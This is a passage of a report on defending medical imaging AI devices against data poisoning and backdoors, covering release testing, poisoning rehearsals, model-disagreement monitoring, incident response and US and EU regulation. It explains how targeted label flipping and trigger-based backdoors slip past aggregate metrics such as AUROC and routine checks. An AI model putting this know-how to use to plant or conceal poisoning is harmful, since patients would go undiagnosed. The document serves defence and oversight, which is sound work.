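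In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024), Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues trained models to detect pneumonia on a public collection of 26,684 chest X-rays, after deliberately relabelling between 5% and 100% of the pneumonia cases in one sex or age group as healthy. When they relabelled 75% of the cases in patients aged up to 20, the model missed significantly more pneumonia in that group, but neither its overall performance nor its AUROC for the group changed significantly.

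The formula for poisoned labels suggests that the AUROC did not reveal the damage because it measures only how scans are ranked. With three-quarters of the labels false, the score for a diseased scan falls to about 0.25, which is below a threshold of 0.5 but still higher than the score for a healthy scan. A manufacturer should therefore report sensitivity at the threshold the device uses.

The lack of a significant overall change is only limited evidence that there was no overall effect, because each comparison used only five training runs. In another experiment, the target group was women, who accounted for 41% of the test images. If more cases are missed among women, the overall number of missed cases must also rise unless the results for men improve. A larger experiment might have shown an overall effect.

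The study also shows that comparing groups with one another can miss poisoning. With half of the youngest group's labels flipped, the share of pneumonia cases the model missed in that group was 4 percentage points below average. With three-quarters flipped, it was 5 points above. At some level of poisoning in between, the group's miss rate would have matched the average, so the manufacturer needs to compare each group with its own earlier result.

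If the test set does not contain a backdoor's trigger, the backdoor will not lower the results of any of these comparisons, no matter how many ordinary cases the manufacturer adds.

### A test plan for each release

The test cases should come from hospitals and data companies that supplied no training data, but they must also cover the patients the device is meant for. Kulkarni and colleagues tested their poisoned models on two outside collections totalling more than 420,000 X-rays. Damage aimed at patients aged 60 to 80 was almost as strong there as in the original test set. Damage aimed at the youngest group did not show up, because neither collection included children. A manufacturer that relied on these collections would have passed a model that missed pneumonia in children.

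The plan should list every patient group, hospital and scanner type for which the manufacturer wants a separate result, and the number of diseased cases in each. The number needed depends on the size of the drop that the test should be able to find. If the old and new versions are tested on different patients, a standard approximation for the number of diseased cases in each test is

*n* = 7.84 × [*s*(1 − *s*) + *s′*(1 − *s′*)] / (*s* − *s′*)²

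where *s* is the old sensitivity and *s′* the new one. This gives an 80% chance of finding the drop, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. Testing both versions on the same patients takes far fewer cases. The middle column below shows the most favourable situation, in which the new version loses some detections and gains none.

| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | Diseased cases needed, same patients | Diseased cases needed in each test, different patients |
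|---|---|---|
| 88% | About 390 | About 3,800 |
| 85% | About 160 | About 680 |
| 80% | About 80 | About 200 |
| 70% | About 40 | About 60 |
| 60% | About 25 | About 30 |

Twenty cases were enough in the opening example only because the drop was so large. To find a drop of 10 points, the manufacturer would need about 80 diseased cases from the affected group. If that group accounts for 4% of patients, a representative test set would need 2,000 diseased cases to include that many, so it is cheaper to collect extra cases from small groups. Kulkarni and colleagues had only 50 test images of patients over 80, including those without pneumonia, and drew no conclusions about that group.

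Testing each group separately also produces false alarms. If nothing has changed, 20 comparisons at the 5% level will produce one apparent drop on average. When a drop appears, the manufacturer should test more cases from the same group rather than reject the version or explain the result away.

It helps to set performance limits before seeing the test results. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry Cybersecurity* (2023), guidance from a coalition of US healthcare organisations, recommends that the manufacturer and hospital agree on the expected performance and its confidence intervals. It also recommends repeating tests at least quarterly, including attempts by outside specialists to break in.

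### Rehearsing an attack

A manufacturer can test its controls by poisoning a copy of its own data. Abtahi and colleagues recommend such exercises mainly to train staff, but a manufacturer can also use them to measure the smallest attack its controls would detect.

One team prepares several copies of the training set and poisons some of them. A second team puts every copy through the normal screening, training and testing without knowing which are poisoned. The clean copies show how often these checks raise false alarms. Both teams must work on a separate system that can't send a model to a hospital, and they should label and lock away the poisoned copies afterwards.

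| Change to the copy | Controls that should notice |
|---|---|
| False labels in one patient group | Independent relabelling; sensitivity by group |
| Files replaced after their hashes were recorded | Hash check |
| Sick patients from one scanner left out | Comparison with the hospital's list of examinations; results by scanner |
| Images with an artificial mark and a false label | Search of the model's features |
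| None | None |

The team should repeat each change at several strengths. If the controls detect false labels when half of a group's cases are relabelled but not when a tenth are, the manufacturer knows roughly how large a change could go undetected. It can then retrain the model with a tenth of the cases relabelled to estimate how many patients that change would harm.

Catching every attack in a small rehearsal gives only modest reassurance. Catching ten out of ten is still compatible, at the 95% level, with controls that catch only 74% of similar attacks. The rehearsal also tests only attacks the team thought of, so someone who didn't design the controls should choose the attacks.

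### Comparing the answers of several models

Another way to look for damage is to run other models on the same patients. Abtahi and colleagues propose detecting poisoning this way with a framework called MEDLEY (Medical Ensemble Diagnostic system with Leveraged Diversity). It keeps each model's answer separate and shows clinicians where the models disagree, whereas systems that combine models usually merge the answers into one, for example by a vote.

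For a chest X-ray reader, the proposed set is the current version, the two before it and models from other manufacturers. The hospital first measures how often they disagree in normal use. It then looks for disagreement that rises suddenly, affects mainly one patient group, or is concentrated in one kind of decision instead of spread across difficult cases. If one manufacturer's model disagrees with the rest, that model is suspect. If the current models agree with each other but not with older versions, Abtahi and colleagues take this as a sign of legitimate change. That inference would be wrong if the current models had all learned from the same poisoned dataset.

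They call all their configurations unvalidated theoretical proposals, and have not assessed the computing cost, the number of alerts or whether clinicians could use them. The framework was originally designed for diagnosis, not security. In *Leveraging Imperfection with MEDLEY*, Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane (2025) gave 12 invented cases to more than 30 language models to show that the system could run. In six of the cases, the most common answer differs from the disease the case is named after. In the case called Wilson's disease, for instance, 90% of the models answered post-traumatic stress disorder. If the names are the intended diagnoses, most of the models confidently gave the same wrong answer in that case.

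The best measured evidence comes from a different system, described in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025). Fang, Johnston and colleagues trained five models to find bleeding in the brain and compared their answers with those of an FDA-cleared device on 2,919 head CT scans.

| Device's answer | All five models agreed with it | At least one disagreed |
|---|---|---|
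| Correct | 1,479 | 848 |
| Wrong | 138 | 454 |

At least one model disagreed with the device in 454 (77%) of its 592 errors, but flagging every disagreement would also have raised 848 false alarms. In the other 138 errors, all six models were wrong. The study divides these into 21 positive and 117 negative cases. Its other accuracy figures fit only if "positive" and "negative" refer to the device's answer, which would mean that all six models missed the same 117 haemorrhages.

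None of these errors were planted, and most of the shared ones involved very faint bleeding or something that closely resembled it. A poisoned device that missed large haemorrhages would probably stand out more, because independently trained models usually agree on those, but this is untested. The method also needs labelled scans to train the comparison models, and Fang and colleagues found that the benefit of more data levelled off only at about 10,000 scans.

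Using models from several companies doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against the 33% expected by chance. In a larger comparison of 349 models, sharing a developer or basic design increased this agreement. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had publicly stated a connection.

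Medical image models may behave differently, but the same causes of shared errors apply to them. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) identifies a common dataset and a common foundation model as two causes. If two products start from the same poisoned foundation model, both could inherit the backdoor and give the same wrong answer. Using different foundation models may not prevent this. Khan and colleagues found that backdoors can carry over from one medical foundation model to another, though how well depends on the direction of transfer and the dataset.

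A hospital should choose comparison models whose training data, labels and base model differ from the device's, and ask each supplier about all three. It can then test the models on verified cases and count how often they make the same mistake as the device. A comparison model that shares most of the device's errors adds little protection.

### What a hospital can monitor

After release, a hospital has several signals to follow, and they become available at very different times.

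| Signal | When it is available | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the model file and threshold | At once | Files that differ from the approved ones | Tampering before approval |
| Scores for a fixed set of old scans | At once | Any change in a locked device | Faults present from the start |
| Share of scans flagged, by scanner and patient group | Within days or weeks | Large shifts | A few lost cases among many false alarms |
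| Disagreement with clinicians or other models | When the second answer arrives | Errors that the clinician or other model doesn't share | Errors that both make |
| Confirmed diagnoses | Weeks to years later | Errors that everyone made at first | Recent errors |

Running a fixed set of old scans through the device is an easy and useful way to check whether it has changed. A locked model should give the same scan the same score every time, apart from tiny rounding differences. If the hospital runs 50 old scans each week and a score changes by more than that between updates, the model or its software has changed.

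The share of scans flagged is easy to track but is a poor measure of how well a device detects rare diseases. Suppose the affected group has 4,000 scans and 20 cancers a year, and the device wrongly flags 5% of healthy scans. It would flag about 217 scans a year before the attack and 207 after. Chance alone can change the yearly count by nearly 30 in either direction.

Clinicians' reports arrive sooner than confirmed diagnoses, but they make the device look better than it is. The hospital initially knows about the cancers that the device flagged and those that clinicians found without it. If *s* is the true sensitivity and *c* the share of the device's misses that clinicians catch, the sensitivity seems to be

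*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *c*)

This assumes that clinicians confirm every cancer the device flags.

| Share of misses that clinicians catch | Apparent sensitivity when the truth is 90% | Apparent sensitivity when the truth is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 92% | 45% |
| 50% | 95% | 57% |
| 20% | 98% | 77% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

In the bottom row, a poisoned device and a good one both appear perfect, so the hospital can't tell them apart until the missed cancers are found. A biopsy result usually takes days or weeks, but a tumour everyone overlooked may go unnoticed until the patient has symptoms or another scan. In a programme that screens people every two years, that could take two years. To compare versions fairly, a hospital should allow each the same follow-up time, for example by counting only cancers confirmed within 12 months of the scan.

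In practice, monitoring is often much less thorough than this. Fang and colleagues report that hospitals check radiology AI after the fact, against labels that radiologists add by hand, and usually for only a small share of cases. Language models can extract diagnoses from radiology reports much faster than radiologists can by hand. *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* (2025) presents this as a way to do large-scale monitoring of devices. But a radiologist who saw the device's answer before writing the report may have repeated its error, as can also happen with labels for retraining.

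### Telling tampering from ordinary change

A drop in performance usually has an innocent cause, such as a new scanner, a new clinic or a change in who gets referred. Abtahi and colleagues acknowledge that such changes can look like poisoning. Their warning signs don't reliably distinguish the two, since a new clinic may bring in mostly one patient group and a scanner update takes effect overnight.

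If the problem appeared around the time of an update, the manufacturer can run the old and new versions on verified scans from before and after the problem began.

| Result | Likely source of the problem |
|---|---|
| The new version does worse on both sets of scans | The retrained model |
| Both versions do worse on the recent scans | The patients, the equipment or an altered input |
| Only the new version does worse, and only on the recent scans | A combination of the two, such as a model that fails on one new scanner |

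The last result could come from a backdoor that the new scanner's signature triggers, or from an accidental failure to include that scanner in the training set. To find out which, the manufacturer has to examine the provenance record and the hospital's list of examinations. The old version is a poor baseline if the same person had already poisoned its data.

If a locked device starts to perform differently without an update, newly poisoned training data can't be the cause. The hospital should check the scans, the threshold and the server, and consider whether someone has started adding a trigger to the scans. Good logs make this work faster, and the Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends that manufacturers build logging for investigations into the product. It also warns that an attack is hard to distinguish from gradual change if nobody defined the expected performance beforehand.

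### How privacy law limits the pooling of records

One hospital may see too few cases to notice a targeted attack. The invented group above has 20 cancers a year at each hospital, so 50 hospitals together would see about 83 a month. A single hospital would need more than four years to see that many.

Pooling patients' records is subject to privacy law. Abtahi and colleagues interpret HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, as letting institutions analyse records for their own operations or for research under certain conditions, such as removing identifying details or signing data-use agreements. Most institutions still avoid large searches of identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data special protection and restricts automated decisions with significant effects on people, but it also allows some processing for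 legitimate security purposes. Abtahi and colleagues see these laws as creating practical hurdles rather than an absolute barrier, and note that their interpretation of both isn't legal advice.

Hospitals can avoid much of the difficulty by sharing counts instead of records. Each month, a hospital could report how many cancers it confirmed in each patient group and on each scanner, and how many of those the device had flagged. Very small counts can still identify someone, so hospitals often merge or withhold them. That would hide the results for rare diseases and small groups, where poisoning is most likely to work. A trusted body, such as a national registry, could instead receive the small counts under a formal agreement and publish only the totals.

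Removing patients' age and sex from the data can also make an attack harder to detect. Kulkarni and colleagues note that models can infer such characteristics from the images themselves, so an attacker may still be able to target a group. Without the recorded age and sex, the manufacturer could find it hard to check the results for that group. It should keep age bands and sex in the test data wherever the law allows.

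### Responding to suspected tampering

A hospital should decide in advance who may switch the device off, including at night, and which results would require it. The person in charge won't know at first whether an attack caused the problem, but the first steps are the same as for a serious accidental fault.

If a hospital suspects tampering with a device that clears scans no clinician reads, it should stop using the device immediately. If radiologists read every scan anyway, the hospital can hide the device's answers and return to the ordinary queue. Restricting the device to certain scanners or patients is reasonable only when there is good evidence that the fault doesn't affect them. The hospital should also tell the manufacturer at this point, because every other customer with that version may have the same fault.

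Before anyone reinstalls the software, which may destroy evidence of tampering, the hospital should copy the model file, threshold, settings and logs, along with the scans the device received and the scores it gave. The manufacturer should keep every version of the training set, the history of label changes and any images that screening excluded. Both should stop automatic deletion, record hashes of the copies, and store the copies and hashes where the usual administrators can't change them, since the attacker may control one of their accounts.

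To restore a trusted version, the manufacturer should look for the last one whose training data predates the suspect material, then test it on the reference test set and on the cases that raised suspicion. It also has to close the route the attacker used, or the restored version may be compromised in the same way. If no version is trustworthy, clinicians continue without the device.

Hospitals should identify and re-read affected cases going back to the day the first affected version went into use, not the day someone noticed a problem. Suppose the poisoned version ran for six months at the invented hospital and processed 2,000 scans from the affected group. Ten of these patients had cancer, and the device missed six of them. A restored version with 90% sensitivity would flag about five of the six. If it also flagged 50 healthy scans that the poisoned version had cleared, radiologists would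 have 55 scans to re-read first, which would take less than two hours at two minutes each.

Reading all 2,000 scans would take about 67 hours, but it is the only way to find cancers that both versions missed. The radiologists should read them without seeing either version's results. If the attack might have affected other groups, the hospital should run the restored version on everyone's scans from those six months. It should also review patients whom the device wrongly flagged, because some may have had unnecessary biopsies or treatment.

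If a second reading changes a patient's diagnosis, a clinician should tell the patient as soon as the new reading is confirmed and give them an appointment for any test or treatment they need. The hospital shouldn't wait to find out who was responsible, which may take months or prove impossible. Patients whose scans are still waiting for a second reading need to know what symptoms to look out for and whom to call. Legal deadlines for reporting to authorities may fall before the re-reading is finished, so the first report may have to describe a suspected fault of unknown cause.

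## Showing a regulator or buyer that the device is protected

A manufacturer has to convince regulators that its device is secure, and hospitals want much of the same evidence before they buy. The law requires only some of this evidence. Regulators recommend a good deal more, and a manufacturer that ignores a recommendation hasn't necessarily broken the law.

### What US law requires

The main binding rule on device cybersecurity in the United States is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*. It applies to any "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. FDA counts even a device with only a USB port as able to connect to the internet. A device that receives scans from a hospital's archive will almost certainly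 qualify.

When a manufacturer applies to FDA to market a cyber device, it must:

- submit a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses after release, including how it will disclose them
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and supply updates for known weaknesses
- provide a software bill of materials, which is a list of the device's software components, including commercial and open-source ones.

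These duties apply to applications submitted since 29 March 2023, according to FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. An older device comes under the law when its manufacturer makes a change that requires FDA review. FDA puts an electronic 510(k) application on hold if its cybersecurity section is inaccurate or lacks the relevant attachments.

Section 524B doesn't mention training data. A software bill of materials can list the library that runs a model without naming any of the hospitals that supplied its training scans. It's unclear whether the duty to keep "related systems" secure covers the computers on which a manufacturer trains its models, because FDA's examples of such systems include update servers and connections to hospital networks but not training systems.

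The Quality Management System Regulation is also binding. Since 2 February 2026 it has incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for how device manufacturers run their operations. Manufacturers must manage risks, validate their designs and make sure suppliers meet their requirements. The duty to control suppliers could reasonably extend to a company that labels scans or sells a pretrained model. But FDA generally doesn't check compliance with this regulation when it reviews a 510(k) application, so clearance is weak evidence that a manufacturer controls its data suppliers.

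### What FDA recommends

FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February, explains how manufacturers can meet these duties. It isn't binding, and manufacturers may use other methods that satisfy the law. According to NSF's *FDA Updates Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026), the new edition adds no technical requirements to the 2025 edition and mainly aligns it with the quality regulation.

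Several FDA recommendations apply to the attacks in this report. A manufacturer should consider threats that enter through its suppliers, assume that an attacker controls the hospital's network, and explain how the device would withstand an attack that could harm many patients at once. It should also judge each risk by how easily someone could exploit the weakness, because FDA considers it impossible to calculate the likelihood of an incident from past data. A manufacturer therefore cannot dismiss poisoning merely because nobody has confirmed a case in a clinical device.

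The guidance is weaker on retraining. FDA's list of changes unlikely to affect cybersecurity includes algorithm changes that leave the software's structure and connections as they were. Retraining usually fits that description, since only the weights change. If such a change needs a new application, the manufacturer need only submit its existing security plan with any changes, a statement about critical weaknesses, and the software bill of materials. A version trained on poisoned data could therefore get the shorter security review, although FDA says it will consider known security concerns whatever the type of change. If a predetermined change control plan already covers the retraining, the manufacturer doesn't submit a new application.

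FDA's separate guidance on AI-enabled devices deals with poisoning directly, but it is still a draft. In the January 2025 version, FDA names data poisoning as a threat to diagnosis and warns that attackers could plant backdoors during training. It suggests that manufacturers authenticate and clean their data, look for anomalies and use hashes to detect changes.

Some of its other suggestions are less helpful. The draft lists adversarial training as a defence against poisoning, but training a model on deliberately altered inputs mainly protects against evasion. Against forged data, it suggests secure multi-party computation, which lets hospitals train a model together without revealing their records. Like encrypted updates in federated learning, this makes forged data harder to trace to the hospital that supplied it.

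The draft calls for at least two security tests: fuzz testing, which sends the device malformed inputs to see whether it fails, and penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in. Neither would normally reveal a backdoor, because a scan containing the trigger is a valid image that the device processes without any visible fault. Penetration testers could find a way into the training data, but only if the manufacturer lets them test the systems that hold it.

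The draft's advice on performance testing may do more to expose poisoning. FDA recommends keeping test data away from the developers and generally taking it from hospitals that supplied no training data. It also asks for separate results by age, sex, race, ethnicity, hospital and equipment. But the groups don't have to be large enough for a statistically reliable result unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about them. A manufacturer could follow this advice with 15 diseased patients in a group, far fewer than the 80 or so needed to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%.

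FDA had not finalized the draft by the start of October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that on 1 October the agency listed finishing it among its top priorities for fiscal 2027, after giving it lower priority in an earlier list. The final version will still be guidance and may differ from the draft.

### What recognition of AAMI CR515 means

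The most specific US document on these threats is CR515:2025, a report by the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), which writes standards for health technology. The report covers attacks on machine-learning devices from data collection to maintenance. It supplements SW96, AAMI's general standard for managing security risks in devices, with advice on machine learning. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells, counts 15 types of threat in the report, including poisoned data, poisoned models and compromised suppliers.

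CR515 is a consensus report, a short form of guidance that AAMI chose because a full standard would have taken longer. In March 2026, AAMI (2026) announced that FDA had added the report to its database of recognised consensus standards. Manufacturers can cite it in an application as a method that FDA accepts, but recognition doesn't oblige them to follow it. A reviewer who sees CR515 cited should still ask which of the 15 threats apply to the device and what the manufacturer did about each.

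### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act addresses poisoning in binding law. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. They must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data (data poisoning) and on pretrained components (model poisoning). The article doesn't specify a test or pass mark, and "where appropriate" lets a manufacturer argue that a measure isn't necessary.

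Article 15 also covers systems that keep learning after release. Their developers must reduce the risk that biased output feeds back into later inputs, as happens when a radiologist repeats a device's error in a report that becomes a training label. It is less clear whether this requirement applies to a locked device that the manufacturer retrains once a year.

The AI Act works alongside the Medical Device Regulation. AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if that regulation requires an outside body, called a notified body, to assess the device, as it does for most diagnostic software. The manufacturer can put the evidence for both laws in one technical file, and the notified body assesses it under the usual procedure for devices. The Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to take account of information security and protect software against unauthorised access, but it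 doesn't mention poisoning.

For medical devices, the AI Act's high-risk duties now start on 2 August 2028. The EU postponed them in an amending law, the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The European Commission's proposed revision of the device rules, from December 2025, would also move medical devices to a part of the Act under which Article 15 would not apply to them directly. A manufacturer should check the status of that proposal before planning for 2028.

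### When an incident must be reported

US and EU law both set binding deadlines for reporting harm, the US in Parts 803 and 806 of FDA's regulations and the EU in Article 87 of the Medical Device Regulation.

| Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US manufacturer | A death or serious injury the device may have contributed to, or a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again | 30 days after learning of it; 5 working days if urgent action is needed to protect public health |
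| US manufacturer | A correction or removal of devices to reduce a risk to health | 10 working days after starting it |
| US hospital | A death, to FDA and the manufacturer; a serious injury, to the manufacturer | 10 working days after learning of it |
| EU manufacturer | A serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health; 2 for a serious threat to public health |

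The duty to report depends on what happened to patients or what the device did, so a manufacturer doesn't have to prove an attack first.

A manufacturer that finds poisoned scans before they reach a released model may not have to report them under these rules, because no device has malfunctioned. Such cases could therefore stay out of the public record, which makes it harder to estimate how often attackers try this.

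### The evidence file

A manufacturer can keep its evidence in one file for regulators, hospitals and its own staff. No law requires this exact set of documents. The table shows what each document should contain to convince a sceptical reviewer, and what would only be paperwork.

| Item | Convincing evidence | Paperwork only |
|---|---|---|
| Data-flow map | Every point between the scanner and the installed device where someone can change scans, labels, weights or thresholds, and who has access | A network diagram that starts with the finished device |
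| Data and model suppliers | Every hospital, labelling company and pretrained model, with versions, hashes and the share of data each supplied | A software bill of materials on its own |
| Threat assessment | Specific attacks, the access each needs, the control against it and a test of that control | "Data poisoning: low likelihood" |
| Screening results | Results by supplier, the false-alarm rate, what happened to flagged images, and the smallest planted attack that the checks found | "All data passed screening" |
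| Group-level tests | Sensitivity for each patient group and scanner at the device's own threshold, with case numbers and the previous versions' results | Overall accuracy, or percentages without case numbers |
| Update plan | Limits set before training, a list of every data change, and approval by someone who didn't train the model | A promise to test each new version |
| Rollback test | A dated record of restoring the old version on a copy of a hospital's system, with the time taken and its scores on the reference test set | A written procedure that nobody has tried |
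| Monitoring plan | The signals to follow, the level at which someone must act, that person's name, and records of past alerts | "We monitor performance continuously" |
| Incident reporting | Who decides at night, whom to call, the legal deadlines, and the results of a rehearsal | A copy of the regulations |

The items should refer to one another. If the data-flow map shows that an outside company can edit labels, the threat assessment should cover the risk of a dishonest employee there, and the screening results should show how many of that company's labels a second reader checked. FDA recommends this kind of traceability between threats, controls and tests. A reviewer can easily find a gap by picking one threat and asking for its test result.

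A reviewer can check the supplier list in the same way, by choosing 30 training scans at random and asking the manufacturer to trace each to its hospital, scanner and labeller. If a tenth of the training scans had no reliable record, the chance of finding at least one of them would be about 96%. The reviewer has to choose the scans, because a manufacturer could pick 30 with reliable records.

For security tests, the reviewer should ask for the testers' original report. FDA recommends that manufacturers submit it for any outside test, along with their reasons for leaving any problem unfixed. The report should explain how independent the testers were, what they were allowed to attack and how long they spent. Even a competent two-day test of the hospital software provides no evidence about the training data.

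The file should also record failures. A reviewer learns much more from a rehearsal result showing how large an attack the controls missed than from a statement that the controls are effective. The manufacturer may worry that such a result will count against it, but a regulator or buyer who wants honest files shouldn't judge a device more harshly because its limits were measured.

Hospitals will rarely see the whole file, since it contains trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. They can still ask for the group-level results, the list of pretrained models and the date of the last rollback test. An independent assessor can read the rest under a confidentiality agreement. FDA recommends giving users the software bill of materials, a description of the device's logs and the date security support ends.

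The purchase contract should require the manufacturer, after the sale, to announce every retraining, report suspected tampering promptly, keep the previous version available and preserve evidence. Without such terms, a hospital may learn about a problem only when the law obliges the manufacturer to act.

### Whether testing for attacks should be compulsory

Current rules arguably leave adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model fail, largely optional. Section 524B doesn't specify any test. FDA's cybersecurity guidance is non-binding, as Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) notes. FDA's AI guidance is a draft, and its minimum tests would miss most backdoors. Manufacturers don't have to follow CR515, and Article 15 doesn't yet apply to medical devices.

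In practice, manufacturers have less freedom than this suggests, because they need FDA's clearance. FDA can ask for more test data and refuse a 510(k) application if the answer is inadequate. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports a dramatic increase in FDA's security questions about AI devices, including questions about data poisoning. This is an impression without figures, from a firm that sells advice on such applications. But the firm also handles these applications, and its account suggests that reviewers already expect an answer on poisoning. Different reviewers may then accept different answers, which would be unfair to manufacturers and hard for a hospital to interpret.

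FDA could make testing compulsory without a new law, because section 524B allows it to add requirements by regulation. The main argument against this is cost, which would fall hardest on small companies and could delay useful devices. The calculation below uses invented figures. It assumes that a fault leads to 250 missed diagnoses a year across 50 hospitals, and that testing costs $300,000 a year and prevents half the harm.

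| What the testing can find | Yearly chance of a fault | Missed diagnoses prevented per year | Cost of preventing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning only | 1 in 1,000 | 0.125 | $2.4 million |
| Poisoning only | 1 in 20 | 6.25 | $48,000 |
| Poisoning and ordinary faults | 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 | About 12.6 | About $24,000 |

Testing, like other precautions, is much easier to justify if it also finds ordinary faults. If the device were used in one hospital instead of 50, every cost in the last column would be 50 times as high.

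These figures favour requiring every manufacturer to keep provenance records and hashes, compare each version with earlier ones, and report sensitivity for each patient group with enough cases to detect a serious drop. Manufacturers should have to search for backdoors and rehearse poisoning attacks only if the device is built on another company's model, is used in many hospitals, or is trusted to clear scans that no clinician reads.

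Such a rule would be more useful if it required each manufacturer to publish which kinds of attack it tried and the smallest one it detected, so that reviewers and hospitals could compare devices. If it only required manufacturers to "test for poisoning", a company could comply by planting an obvious white square in its training images and detecting it.
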